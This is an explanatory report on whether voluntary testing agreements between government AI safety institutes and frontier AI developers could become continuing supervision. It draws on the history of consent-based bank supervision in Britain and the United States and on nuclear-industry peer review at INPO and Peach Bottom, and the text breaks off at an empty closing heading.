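# Voluntary access agreements between government AI safety institutes and AI developers, and whether they could become continuing supervision

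## Model testing and continuing supervision compared

Under voluntary access agreements, companies that build the most capable AI models let government institutes test those models, often before public release. No law requires a company to sign one, and a company that stops cooperating faces no penalty. Britain and the United States are the main countries that use these agreements.

Unlike model testers, bank supervisors examine a whole firm year after year, whether or not it is launching anything. They ask who made a decision and why, and they tell the board what to fix. Whether voluntary testing could grow into this kind of supervision depends first on how different the two activities are.

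### Developers and institutes

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks rather than do one job such as recognising faces. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. The law has no settled term. An American executive order used "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these are not synonymous. Both terms define a type of model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would define the company instead. Their sample definition covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a year on developing such models, and they estimate that five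 to ten American firms are at the frontier.

A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies. The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. According to its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

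The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute in 2024, when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that NIST announced as a basis for testing and research. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. NIST's page under that name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as a contact point for industry that makes voluntary agreements and tests for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Its job also includes guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. Neither government has given its institute the task of judging how a developer runs itself.

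Some of this cooperation takes the form of a memorandum of understanding, a written record of what two parties intend to do together. The AI Security Institute, for instance, has one with Google DeepMind for research. Governments usually choose this form because they do not want a contract, and they commonly add a clause saying that it creates no legal obligations, though particular terms, such as those on confidentiality, may still bind. English and American courts look at whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not at the document's title, so a memorandum can be a contract if its wording is firm enough. A developer that withdraws from a non-binding memorandum breaks its word, but no court will order it to resume cooperating.

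### What a passed test leaves out

Larkfield, an invented company, is about to release a model. An institute has the model for two weeks and checks how much it would help a novice break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. The institute finds nothing alarming and tells the company so.

In the same fortnight, Larkfield's own security staff ask for a month's delay. Engineers have been using the model inside the company since the spring, and it has had access to its successor's code, but nobody has been checking what it does. The head of product, whose bonus depends on the release date, overrules the security staff. The board paper's only line on safety is "outside testing complete, no blocking issues". One of the security staff considers writing to a director but decides against it because the last colleague who did so missed her promotion.

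The institute's result and the line in the board paper are both correct. The problem is Larkfield's governance (who makes decisions, who checks them, and what reaches the board) and its risk culture, the shared habits and pressures that shape how staff treat risk, including whether they report bad news. Reviewers in nuclear power and banking have developed methods for examining culture, even though it sounds vague. The institute would have learned nothing about Larkfield's governance or culture from two more weeks with the model. The same people will handle Larkfield's next model, which may be dangerous.

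Ball and Ramakrishnan offer serious arguments for examining the company. They list failures that rules about models cannot address: a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and a foreign state steals it, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolishes an internal check on its own conduct. They note that a medicine doesn't usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve the product, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think AI is closer to banking because a model's safety depends on the monitoring, security and other software around it, all of which the developer keeps changing.

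Developers' internal use of models widens the gap between model testing and continuing supervision. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the most serious future risks will arise before release, when developers use their newest models for AI research. Testing that begins when a product is nearly ready comes too late to address those risks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that oversight of a firm could cover every model it develops, for internal or public use, along with its business practices and internal processes.

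Testing is still useful, and the line between examining a model and examining a company is less clear than the Larkfield story suggests. The AI Security Institute reports that its close work with developers gives it privileged access to how they build their systems, and that it supports their safety decisions. People who spend weeks with a company's engineers learn about the company, but they have no duty to record what they learn, and the company doesn't have to respond if they do.

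### Regulation, supervision and enforcement

Regulation, in the narrow sense, is rule-making. In enforcement, an authority establishes that a firm broke a rule and imposes a fine, an order or a ban. Supervision comes between the two. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* says supervision is needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk, or every failure to manage one. Examiners therefore judge how well a bank handles its risks and require it to act when it handles them badly, but they do not run the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities* describes regulation and supervision as "distinct, but complementary".

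Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, says supervision consists of powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. A supervisor can use that discretion to raise a concern privately, demand changes or delay a launch. Discretion matters most where the standard is general. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of requiring developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". It recommends close oversight of how they comply, because somebody has to decide what is acceptable in a given case.

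A rule-maker could require companies to send their boards a safety report before each release, and an enforcement agency could fine a company that didn't. Larkfield sent its board a report, so neither would have much reason to act. A supervisor would read the report, ask the security staff what they had wanted in it, and ask the head of product how he became comfortable with his decision.

Continuing supervision requires staff. In 2014, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the Federal Reserve assigned each of the eight largest American bank holding companies a team of 15 to 20 people who worked on nothing else. They spent most of their time reading reports, some of which arrived daily. They first checked whether the bank's own risk management was sound, and examined the underlying data when something seemed wrong. Working in the bank's building mattered less. Some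 American supervisors are stationed there permanently, while British supervisors tend not to be.

### A seven-part test

The nearest thing banking has to an agreed description of this work is the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). The committee sets common standards for banking supervisors, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the principles to assess national systems. The detailed criteria, which appear in the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), supply most of the following test. An arrangement between a government and an AI developer amounts to continuing supervision to the extent that it has:

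1. A standing entitlement to information. The supervisor can ask for documents, data and interviews whenever it sees a reason, without negotiating each time. Bank supervisors have full access to the board, management, staff and records. For AI, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes access to whatever evidence the developer's safety team relies on, such as logs of what models produce, but sees little need for the training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive.
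2. Coverage of the whole firm, including the board, pay and promotion, and internal use of models. The Basel Committee expects supervisors to look at culture, at whether pay rewards prudent risk-taking, and at whether staff who report wrongdoing have protection from reprisals.
3. A regular cycle that does not depend on releases. The examination comes round because a year has passed. Unscheduled questions come on top.
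4. Written findings. A finding is a supervisor's written judgement that something in the firm is deficient and should be put right. Bank supervisors may deliver routine results in a meeting, but a demand for significant corrective action goes to the board in writing, which makes it harder for a manager to reduce it to one reassuring line.
5. Follow-up until the firm has remedied the finding. The bank sends progress reports, and the supervisor checks the work for itself and returns to the board if it stalls.
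6. A consequence if the firm does not remedy it. For banks the scale runs from limits on their activities, through the removal of managers and directors, to loss of the licence.
7. Durability, which has two halves: the firm cannot easily leave, and the supervisor outlasts a change of government. Only licensed and supervised institutions may take deposits from the public, so a bank that wants to escape supervision has to stop being a bank. On the other side, the head of the supervisory authority serves a minimum term, and a government can remove him or her only for reasons such as misconduct or others laid down in law.

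The Basel Committee assumes legislation at almost every step. If the test required legislation too, it would rule out supervision by consent (official oversight that a firm accepts without a legal duty and may leave) before any evidence was considered. It is fairer to apply the test to what happens in practice than to what a statute provides. A developer could grant standing access by contract. It might stay in an arrangement for decades because leaving would alarm its customers, or remedy a finding because the supervisor would otherwise publish it. The test's last two conditions are the hardest to read this way, because an arrangement is voluntary only if the developer is free to leave.

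An arrangement that met all seven could still fail. Supervisors depend on the firm to select and organise what they read, and managers can settle matters in unrecorded conversations. Officials who spend years with one company may come to share its views or hope to work there. Wills adds that discretion can turn arbitrary, that firms may not know how to comply, and that a supervisor holding a developer's secrets is a target for hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he supports supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job, and he believes frontier AI is such a case. Banks can appeal against examination results, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* notes that regulators often settle such disputes by informal discussion.

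### Two views of consent

Many people who have thought about the institutes believe that developers are candid with institutes they trust and would stop being candid if disclosure were compulsory. A company that expects an official to use its disclosures against it will send them through its lawyers and answer only what it is asked. An engineer who finds something odd in a model is more likely to call a tester who can help fix it than an inspector who can fine her employer. The UK government made a version of this argument in 2023. Developers then had no clear way to tell government what they knew, and competition law and commercial secrecy limited what they could tell each other, so the institute would serve as a trusted intermediary. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents the institute's voluntary work with Anthropic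 and OpenAI as helping government learn about the risks and the companies strengthen their safeguards.

People who favour legislation offer support for this. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property brought a company under regulation, companies would have a reason not to look for it. They are criticising a particular way of drafting statutes, but the worry applies to any regime in which being honest leaves a company worse off.

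The opposing view is that consent fails exactly when supervision is needed. A developer has little reason to refuse cooperation while the results are good. It has most reason to withdraw when an official wants to delay a release on which the company has staked billions, or to see the papers behind a decision the chief executive would rather not discuss. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the UK institute highly effective, but they note that it has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill, and they describe its way of working as under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

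*The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a statement by the American advocacy group ARI, goes further, accusing all three leading developers of abandoning or sidestepping their own safety promises within about two years, with no outside rule to stop them. ARI was arguing for a federal law, and promises that companies make to themselves differ from agreements with a government. Such promises are still evidence of what happens to voluntary commitments under commercial pressure.

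Much of the disagreement is about what makes developers candid. Wills thinks supervisors can earn candour while holding real power, because firms learn that openness brings lighter treatment. His scheme would forbid developers to carry out certain activities, such as very large training runs, unless they submitted to supervision. On his view, firms talk openly because supervisors use their power with restraint, which an institute without power cannot offer. Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that banks have had generations to learn how examiners respond to bad news, whereas an AI developer facing a new statutory supervisor would have to guess, and would probably guess cautiously. Years of smooth cooperation would be consistent with either view. A better test would be a case in which an institute reports a problem that is expensive to fix, and the developer has to either act on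 it or end the relationship.

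## Banks supervised by consent in Britain and the United States, 1946 to 2008

Banks have accepted continuing supervision that no law required. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, supervised British banks this way for decades. From 2004 to 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, supervised five investment banks that had volunteered. Both arrangements failed, and each was discredited by a crisis. Reliance on consent was only part of the problem, and in the American case probably the smaller part.

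### The Bank of England's circle

Parliament took the Bank of England into public ownership in 1946 and gave it a reserve power over other banks. Section 4 of the *Bank of England Act 1946* allowed the Bank to request information from "bankers" and make recommendations to them. If a banker ignored a request, the Bank could issue a direction, but only after the Treasury had heard the banker's side and authorised it. The Bank could not ask about an individual customer, and the section set no penalty for disobedience.

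The section applied only to people whom the Treasury had declared to be bankers. The Treasury never declared anyone, so the power covered nobody for more than thirty years. The Bank of England confirmed in a 1978 paper on the crisis of the mid-1970s that there had been no declarations and that it had never issued a direction. The power may have had some value as a threat, since the Treasury could have signed an order at short notice, but the Bank did not explain its influence that way. George Blunden, then the official in charge of supervision, accepted in *The supervision of the UK banking system* (1975) that the Bank could point to no specific legislation as the basis of its authority.

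The Discount Office, a department of about fifteen people, did this work. It had taken on the job in the nineteenth century, when banks did much of their business in bills of exchange (tradable promises to pay on a later date) and the office saw many of them. The Bank of England's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, another paper of 1978, calls the office the Bank's "eyes and ears". The office kept its closest watch on the specialist firms that traded and guaranteed bills, whose senior managers came in every year to go through the balance sheet and discuss their plans. For most other British banks, the staff analysed the annual accounts and usually followed up with an interview. The largest banks, the clearing banks that handled the country's cheques, had one of the least formal examinations. They were in constant touch with the Bank but held no meetings specifically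 about their balance sheets.

The staff also kept track of what people in the City of London, the financial district, thought of a bank's managers. The Bank considered this at least as informative as the accounts, because trouble usually showed first in the management. When the Governor disliked what he heard, he could signal his disapproval, which the City called "the Governor's eyebrow", and bankers were supposed to act on it.

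Bankers listened to the Bank because it controlled, or advised on, nearly everything that marked a firm as a proper bank. It decided whether to open an account for a firm and whether to buy, at the best rate, bills that the firm had guaranteed. The Treasury took the Bank's advice on who could deal in foreign exchange. The Board of Trade, the department responsible for company law, consulted the Bank about who could keep part of their reserves hidden from shareholders and who could advertise for deposits without the usual restrictions. The Bank described these privileges as a "status ladder" that a firm climbed as its reputation grew. A banker could withhold his consent without risking a fine, but he would put at risk the Bank's good opinion, on which his standing depended.

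### The fringe and the crisis of 1973 to 1975

The Bank of England had no hold over firms that did not seek recognition as banks. Anyone could take deposits from the public and lend them out. No licence or supervisory requirement applied outside the established banking system, according to the Bank's *Competition, innovation and regulation in British banking* (1983). The Discount Office had no regular contact with such firms until they became serious candidates for recognition. The Bank defended this gap as a source of competition and new firms.

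Official policy then helped the outsiders grow. Section 123 of the Companies Act 1967 allowed the Board of Trade to certify that a firm was genuinely carrying on a banking business. The certificate's only purpose was to exempt the holder from the laws on moneylenders. Officials considered what kind of business a firm did without judging how well it did it, and they could not easily withdraw a certificate. Holders could nevertheless give the impression that a government department had recognised them as banks.

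Meanwhile the authorities were limiting lending by the recognised banks, which complied. Borrowers they turned away went to fringe firms and paid more. The larger finance houses, which lent mainly for purchases on instalments, agreed in 1965 to observe the same limits, but several other firms resisted. The Bank considered whether it could use the 1946 Act to compel them. It doubted that it could or should, and it thought that treating fringe firms as "bankers" would mislead the public by giving them a status they had not earned.

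In 1971 the authorities lifted the lending limits and expected the fringe to shrink, but a property boom kept it growing. Fringe firms borrowed in the money markets, mostly for short periods, and lent to property developers who would need the money for years. In November 1973 London and County Securities, a company with a section 123 certificate, could not renew its deposits. Lenders began to pull their money out of every firm that resembled it.

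On 28 December the Bank of England and the English and Scottish clearing banks held the first meeting of a rescue committee that became known as "the lifeboat". Most of the money leaving the fringe banks was going into the clearing banks, so the committee lent it back to firms that looked solvent. By August 1974 it had committed nearly £1.2 billion, or about 40% of the clearing banks' capital and reserves. The clearing banks would not commit more, and the Bank took on the extra risk alone. Support peaked at £1,285 million in March 1975. The lifeboat helped 26 companies, eight of which ended in receivership or liquidation.

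Eighteen of the 26 held section 123 certificates, which put them outside the Bank's supervision, but five were banks with one of the higher recognitions. The Discount Office had been watching those five, as well as Slater Walker Limited, an authorised bank that the Bank had to rescue on its own account in late 1975. These figures come from the Bank, which had an interest in directing attention to the fringe. The Property Chronicle reports that the Bank has destroyed most of its archive on the episode, so historians will struggle to establish what the fifteen people in the Discount Office knew beforehand.

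### Statute in two attempts

The Bank first responded with more supervision by consent. In the summer of 1974 it replaced the Discount Office's supervisory staff with a larger section, which had about seventy people by 1978. Around 100 banks and 60 other deposit-taking companies began to send in quarterly returns and attend interviews. The returns covered large loans, bad debts, business with companies connected to the directors, and how soon the firm would have to repay its borrowing. No new law required any of this. According to the Bank of England, firms that would have resisted a year or two earlier "positively welcomed it". In September 1974 the Bank also asked the shareholders of banks established in London for letters accepting a moral commitment to support them in difficulty, and received them.

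Voluntary supervision can evidently deepen very quickly. The circumstances were unusual, however, because the firms were frightened and the organisation asking for their returns was also running the lifeboat rescue.

In March 1976, according to Hansard (1976), the record of parliamentary debates, the Labour MP Ian Wrigglesworth told ministers that many of his colleagues doubted the Bank could supervise the City while acting as its spokesman, and complained that it did not answer to Parliament for its supervision. In December 1977 the European Economic Community adopted a directive that required member states to license deposit-taking institutions, which Britain had never done. The Banking Act followed in April 1979. In Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards*, Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, said the Act gave the Bank's existing supervision a statutory basis and extended it to nearly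 all deposit-takers.

The Act created two classes of institution. Most of the new powers applied to the lower class, the licensed deposit-takers, which had to report to the Bank every quarter. The drafters assumed that the upper class, the "recognised banks", would go on reporting voluntarily. The Bank kept wide discretion and used it to preserve its old way of supervising, which it had praised as "progressive, participative and personal" in the paper it published before the Act.

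Johnson Matthey Bankers was a recognised bank, one of those that the authorities trusted most and the 1979 Act treated most lightly. It belonged to a precious-metals group and traded in gold bullion, and when it failed in 1984 the Bank of England stepped in to protect confidence in the gold market. In June 1985 the government said the case had exposed "serious shortcomings" in both the law and the Bank's procedures, and pointed out that licensed deposit-takers had been under the stricter regime (Hansard, 1985).

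A second Banking Act, in 1987, abolished the distinction. The Bank could now impose restrictions on any bank, including removing a director or manager, and auditors could report concerns to it. The *Banking Act 1987* also set up a Board of Banking Supervision to monitor the Bank's work as supervisor. The Chancellor and the Governor jointly appointed its independent members, who had no executive job at the Bank. The Bank had to report to the board regularly and give the independent members any information they reasonably requested. Supervisors began meeting banks about twice a year and publishing an annual account of their work.

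### The SEC's bargain with the investment banks

The American programme began with a gap in the law. The SEC regulated broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and for customers, but it did not regulate the parent companies of the large ones. SEC Chairman Christopher Cox said in May 2008 that no law required the parent of an investment bank to calculate capital, or keep enough ready cash, for the whole group. (Capital is what a firm owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses.) When the programme began, the European Union was also about to restrict American firms that could not show that somebody supervised them as a group.

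In 2004 the SEC offered investment banks a deal called the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A parent company agreed to let the SEC examine its books and those of its otherwise unregulated subsidiaries. It also agreed to maintain a system for controlling risk, report its capital by the Basel Committee's method, and hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. In return, its broker-dealer could calculate its own required capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard ratios, which was usually to its advantage. European regulators would also accept the SEC as the group's supervisor. The fullest account of the programme is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), report number 446-A.

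Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined the SEC's programme. They could leave at any time, but would lose both benefits if they did. On paper, the programme met the first two conditions of the seven-part test, because the SEC could ask for what it wanted and look at the whole group.

The programme employed only about 25 staff in early 2008. About thirteen of them monitored the firms in teams of three, mainly through meetings and informal discussions. The Federal Reserve later assigned far larger teams to the largest banks. Another seven SEC staff carried out inspections, and their office had no head. In March 2007 Cox had moved responsibility for inspections to the division that ran the programme, so that the same people would monitor and inspect. Eighteen months later the division had not completed any inspections.

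The SEC had also rushed at the start, admitting four of the five firms before completing the inspections that were supposed to come first. At Bear Stearns, inspectors had found that the firm was not keeping its internal auditors' working papers. According to an internal memorandum, this had to be settled before approval. The SEC approved the firm in November 2005 anyway, accepted its assurance that it had fixed the problem, and never checked.

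### What the staff saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns collapsed in the week of 10 March 2008. Lenders began refusing it money, even against good collateral, and by 16 March it had agreed to sell itself to JP Morgan with help from the Federal Reserve. Senator Charles Grassley asked for an audit of the SEC's role, and the auditors hired a finance professor, Albert Kyle, to read the SEC staff's internal memoranda.

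The memoranda showed that the staff knew before Bear Stearns joined that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for several years, at times beyond the firm's own limits. They also knew that it had borrowed heavily. Shortly before it collapsed, the firm had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of roughly 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. In 2006, when one of its subsidiaries ran into difficulty, the staff identified what Kyle considered precisely the risks that produced the American mortgage crisis less than a year later. But the SEC Office of Inspector General found no sign that the staff tried to limit the mortgage holdings or reduce the borrowing.

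They had also seen weaknesses in the organisation. Bear Stearns's risk managers were experts in exotic derivatives, but the firm was moving further into mortgages. The risk managers were short of people, and key staff left at a critical time. Those who checked the trading models sat at the same desk as the traders, which Kyle thought might help them talk to each other, but with some loss of independence. The review of the mortgage models should have been finished before the crisis began, but it was still in progress when the firm collapsed. The auditors concluded that in 2006 the SEC had missed a chance to push the firm hard on all of this.

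Part of the explanation is that the staff recorded problems in emails and monthly memoranda and had no system for tracking whether a firm had dealt with them. When inspections moved from one office to another in 2007, each assumed the other was responsible for the old office's unresolved findings.

The auditors also reported that the staff had never spoken to the directors or chief executive of any of the five firms about how much risk they were willing to take. The auditors thought these conversations could have shown whether Bear Stearns's board wanted the growing mortgage position, and whether executives were borrowing more to reach revenue targets that determined their pay. Such conversations would have been the part of the programme closest to supervising governance. The firms had already agreed to supervision of the whole group, and nothing in the audit suggests that a director had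 turned down a meeting.

The SEC division that ran the programme objected strongly to the report. It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and had treated informal notes as settled conclusions. It also argued that a supervisor's job was to check whether Bear Stearns measured and controlled its mortgage risk, not to choose the firm's business strategy. Many bank supervisors would agree. But the staff's notes were largely about poor measurement and control, so the division had problems to act on even under its own view of its job. The auditors did not claim to know why Bear Stearns had failed or whether better supervision would have saved it.

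In his response to the audit, Cox wrote that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms could opt out whenever they chose and this had weakened the SEC's mandate. He ended the programme in the same month, September 2008. By then it had no independent investment banks left to supervise: Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve.

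### Voluntariness and the other causes

In Britain, some firms escaped supervision largely because it was voluntary. The Bank could influence firms that wanted its approval, but fringe firms could attract deposits without it, and they did better business when the recognised banks obeyed requests to lend less. If a voluntary scheme burdens its members, they will lose customers to firms that stay out. A licensing law largely closed this gap in 1979.

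But a law would not have stopped the fringe from lending short-term deposits to property developers. Fifteen people reading annual accounts would have missed much whatever their powers, and some of the banks they supervised got into trouble. Banks also failed in countries with statutory supervision in the same period. Bankhaus Herstatt in Germany closed in June 1974 after huge losses on foreign exchange, and Franklin National Bank in New York failed that October. Later that year the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks in the United States, said his office was closely watching 150 institutions.

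The failure of Johnson Matthey Bankers is harder to classify. It came five years after Parliament passed the Act, which suggests that a statute alone does little if the supervisor keeps its old habits. But those habits had lasted longest in the supervision of recognised banks, where the Act still relied on goodwill, so that reliance may also have contributed to the failure.

Cox's verdict on the American programme deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because he headed the agency that had run it and blaming the law was more comfortable than blaming his staff. The division told the auditors that a firm's freedom to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose tougher requirements, but in its formal reply it insisted that it had always had the authority to make a firm raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. Both accounts could be true, since a supervisor may hesitate to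 use its power on a firm that can leave.

There is little sign that the SEC ever tested whether a firm would leave rather than meet a demand. Kyle found no evidence that SEC staff had ordered Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, or even pressed it informally to do so. On that evidence, Bear Stearns had no demand to escape by leaving. Defenders of Cox's view can answer that the right to leave still weakened supervision, because supervisors who fear a refusal stop asking, and so no refusal appears in the files.

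A second audit makes that answer less convincing. The same SEC division ran a programme under a 1990 law that required 146 broker-dealers to file information about the risks in their wider groups. Nearly a third had not filed. The division had not enforced the requirement, and it reviewed only six firms' filings in depth. InvestmentNews' *SEC criticized for poor oversight of brokerage firms* reported that Edward Markey, the congressman who wrote the law, complained that the SEC had failed to implement it diligently. The division was passive even though firms could not opt out of this programme, so thin staffing and a reluctance to press large firms seem to have mattered more than the freedom to leave.

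The standards were also too weak. Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. In early March 2008 it had about $21 billion in cash and assets it could sell easily, when the programme required $5 billion. But the SEC had assumed that a firm with good collateral could always borrow against it, and that assumption proved wrong within days. Critics have also blamed the programme for removing a limit on borrowing. The division replied that the five firms' broker-dealers had not been under that limit before 2004 either.

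Bank supervisors with full statutory powers relied on the same international capital standard. The division compared its work to building a ten-foot levee where the standard required eight feet, and then being hit by a fifteen-foot surge. It had a point, since IndyMac in California and Northern Rock in Britain also failed under supervisors who did not depend on consent. If Congress had made the programme compulsory in 2004 and changed nothing else, Bear Stearns would probably still have collapsed. But this defence applies only to how much capital was required, not to the staff's failure to act on the weaknesses in risk management they had noted in 2005 and 2006.

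Consent held up better than Cox's phrase suggests, because in both countries the supervisor had something to offer. The Bank of England could help a firm gain higher status, and in 1974 it could keep one from failing. The SEC could offer lighter capital rules and an easier time operating in Europe. A government institute that wanted to move from testing AI models to supervising AI companies would have to find a comparable incentive, and few are as persuasive as emergency funding. Within a week of Lehman's bankruptcy filing in September 2008, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had requested and obtained the Federal Reserve's approval to become bank holding companies, which put them under compulsory supervision by the one agency that could lend to them in a panic.

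## Outside review of management and culture in nuclear power and banking, 1979 to 2023

The SEC's staff never asked the directors of Bear Stearns how much risk they wanted to take. In American nuclear power, outsiders had been examining managers' standards and attitudes since the early 1980s, although no law required utilities to let them in. The Dutch central bank has done similar work in financial firms since about 2010, with statutory backing. British banks paid a private body to do a version of this work from 2015 until 2023, when the body could no longer rely on their funding.

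### How INPO evaluates a plant

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, as well as obey strict government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company funded mainly by their dues and overseen by a board of their senior executives. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company responsible for running a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to it from the start.

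INPO operates alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them down. The NRC checks whether a plant obeys the rules, while INPO judges it against a higher standard and looks at how people work as well as at the equipment. The utilities had a selfish reason to want this, because another serious accident at any plant would have hurt all of them. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after that predicament. He conducted well over a hundred interviews, found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling, and credited self-regulation with much of the improvement.

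The fullest outside description of INPO's work comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied it as a possible model for the oil industry. A traditional evaluation, which took place about every two years, went like this:

1. The plant sent in its data, and a team of 15 to 20 people spent two weeks analysing it. About a third were permanent INPO staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were specialists whom other utilities lent for that one visit.
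2. The team spent two weeks at the plant. Its members watched operators hand over to the next shift, followed maintenance work and observed control-room crews handling emergencies on a simulator. Field notes from the 1980s list what the evaluators saw as numbered facts, and after each conclusion give the numbers of the facts behind it.
3. The team's manager concentrated on leadership, the organisation and safety culture, which the industry defines as the values and behaviour that make nuclear safety the overriding priority.
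4. The team spent about a week agreeing on its findings and writing the report, and perhaps another going through it with INPO's president.
5. At an exit meeting, the utility's chief executive heard the plant's strengths, its weaknesses and an overall grade. INPO often kept its more subjective comments out of the written report and gave them to the chief executive in person.
6. The plant committed itself in writing to specific remedies, and later visitors checked whether they had worked. A plant with a poor grade got extra visits.

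INPO also reviews the headquarters of companies that own several plants. It now supplements visits with continuous monitoring. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO twice a quarter sends each plant's leaders a summary of its view of them. No statute requires this arrangement, but it has the regular cycle, written findings and follow-up included in the seven-part test.

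### Grades, peers and insurance

The grades began with an overall judgement of each plant that INPO prepared for a meeting of chief executives in 1983. INPO later graded plants on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The oil spill commission reported that by 2011 INPO's president was gathering the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room each year and telling them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner for the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

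Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures utilities against damage to their own plants, sees INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. It also expects each utility to belong to INPO or to show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried the second option, and the commission expected that the insurer's board would soon discuss withdrawing cover from any that did. So although a utility is free to leave INPO, it would risk losing its insurance.

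INPO can also suspend a member that will not respond, after taking the matter to the member's chief executive and then its board. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member.

In return for accepting this pressure, utilities get confidentiality. INPO does not publish its evaluations, and members try to keep them out of lawsuits. The NRC may read a plant's report if the utility shares it, which INPO encourages utilities to do. But if INPO learns of a defect or breach that federal rules require someone to report, and the utility does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC knows about it.

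### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. Its dealings with INPO are documented in unusual detail because INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a January 1988 letter to the company's board and attached his evaluators' notes. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter and notes to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found declining performance at Peach Bottom. At the exit meeting they told the chief executive that managers at many levels would not confront poor work. Plant managers believed that headquarters might overrule them if they tried. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985. The team recorded 431 shortcomings, 141 of which concerned how individuals did their jobs, and gave the plant a grade of 5. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit, and only three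 others had received that grade.

The company's executives came to the exit meeting well prepared. They successfully challenged four or five of the findings, and the discussion focused on those. A week later, Pate wrote to the chief executive that the company was using its experience to defend the status quo, and that nothing would improve until the chief executive personally acknowledged the need for change. The chief executive replied that Pate had misread the company's response, and that an extensive improvement programme was under way. When a small INPO team went back in April 1986, it saw a technical adviser kick the operator of a running reactor behind the knee so that his legs buckled. The supervisors who saw it did not reprimand the adviser.

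In November 1986 INPO raised the plant's grade to 4, citing progress in several areas. It had visited in October and probably missed the worst of the problem, which was that night-shift operators were sleeping on duty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, the NRC later found that they had been doing so for at least five months before the end of March 1987, which would put the start in or before October.

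Engineers from General Electric exposed the sleeping. The utility had hired six of them in late 1986 to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. They told the utility's managers what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that its regional office received the information on 24 March. A week later the NRC ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC's notice and Pate's own letter both indicate that the engineers' report prompted the order, although the oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns.

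In more than two years of warnings, INPO had correctly identified the problems with the company's management but failed to correct them. Pate's chronology mentions approaches to the chief executive and his deputy before the shutdown, but none to the board of directors. As far as the chronology shows, the insurer did not help either, although the company had authorised INPO to send the insurer every evaluation from November 1984. According to the oil spill commission's account, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom stayed open for nearly fifteen months after it received one.

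The NRC had not done much better by talking, and its legal power made no visible difference to the control room until it used that power. In June 1986 it sent the company a report in which it criticized defensive management and sloppy work, and its most senior official asked the chief executive to come to Washington. The NRC's chairman spoke to the chief executive privately that November.

### What the shutdown changed

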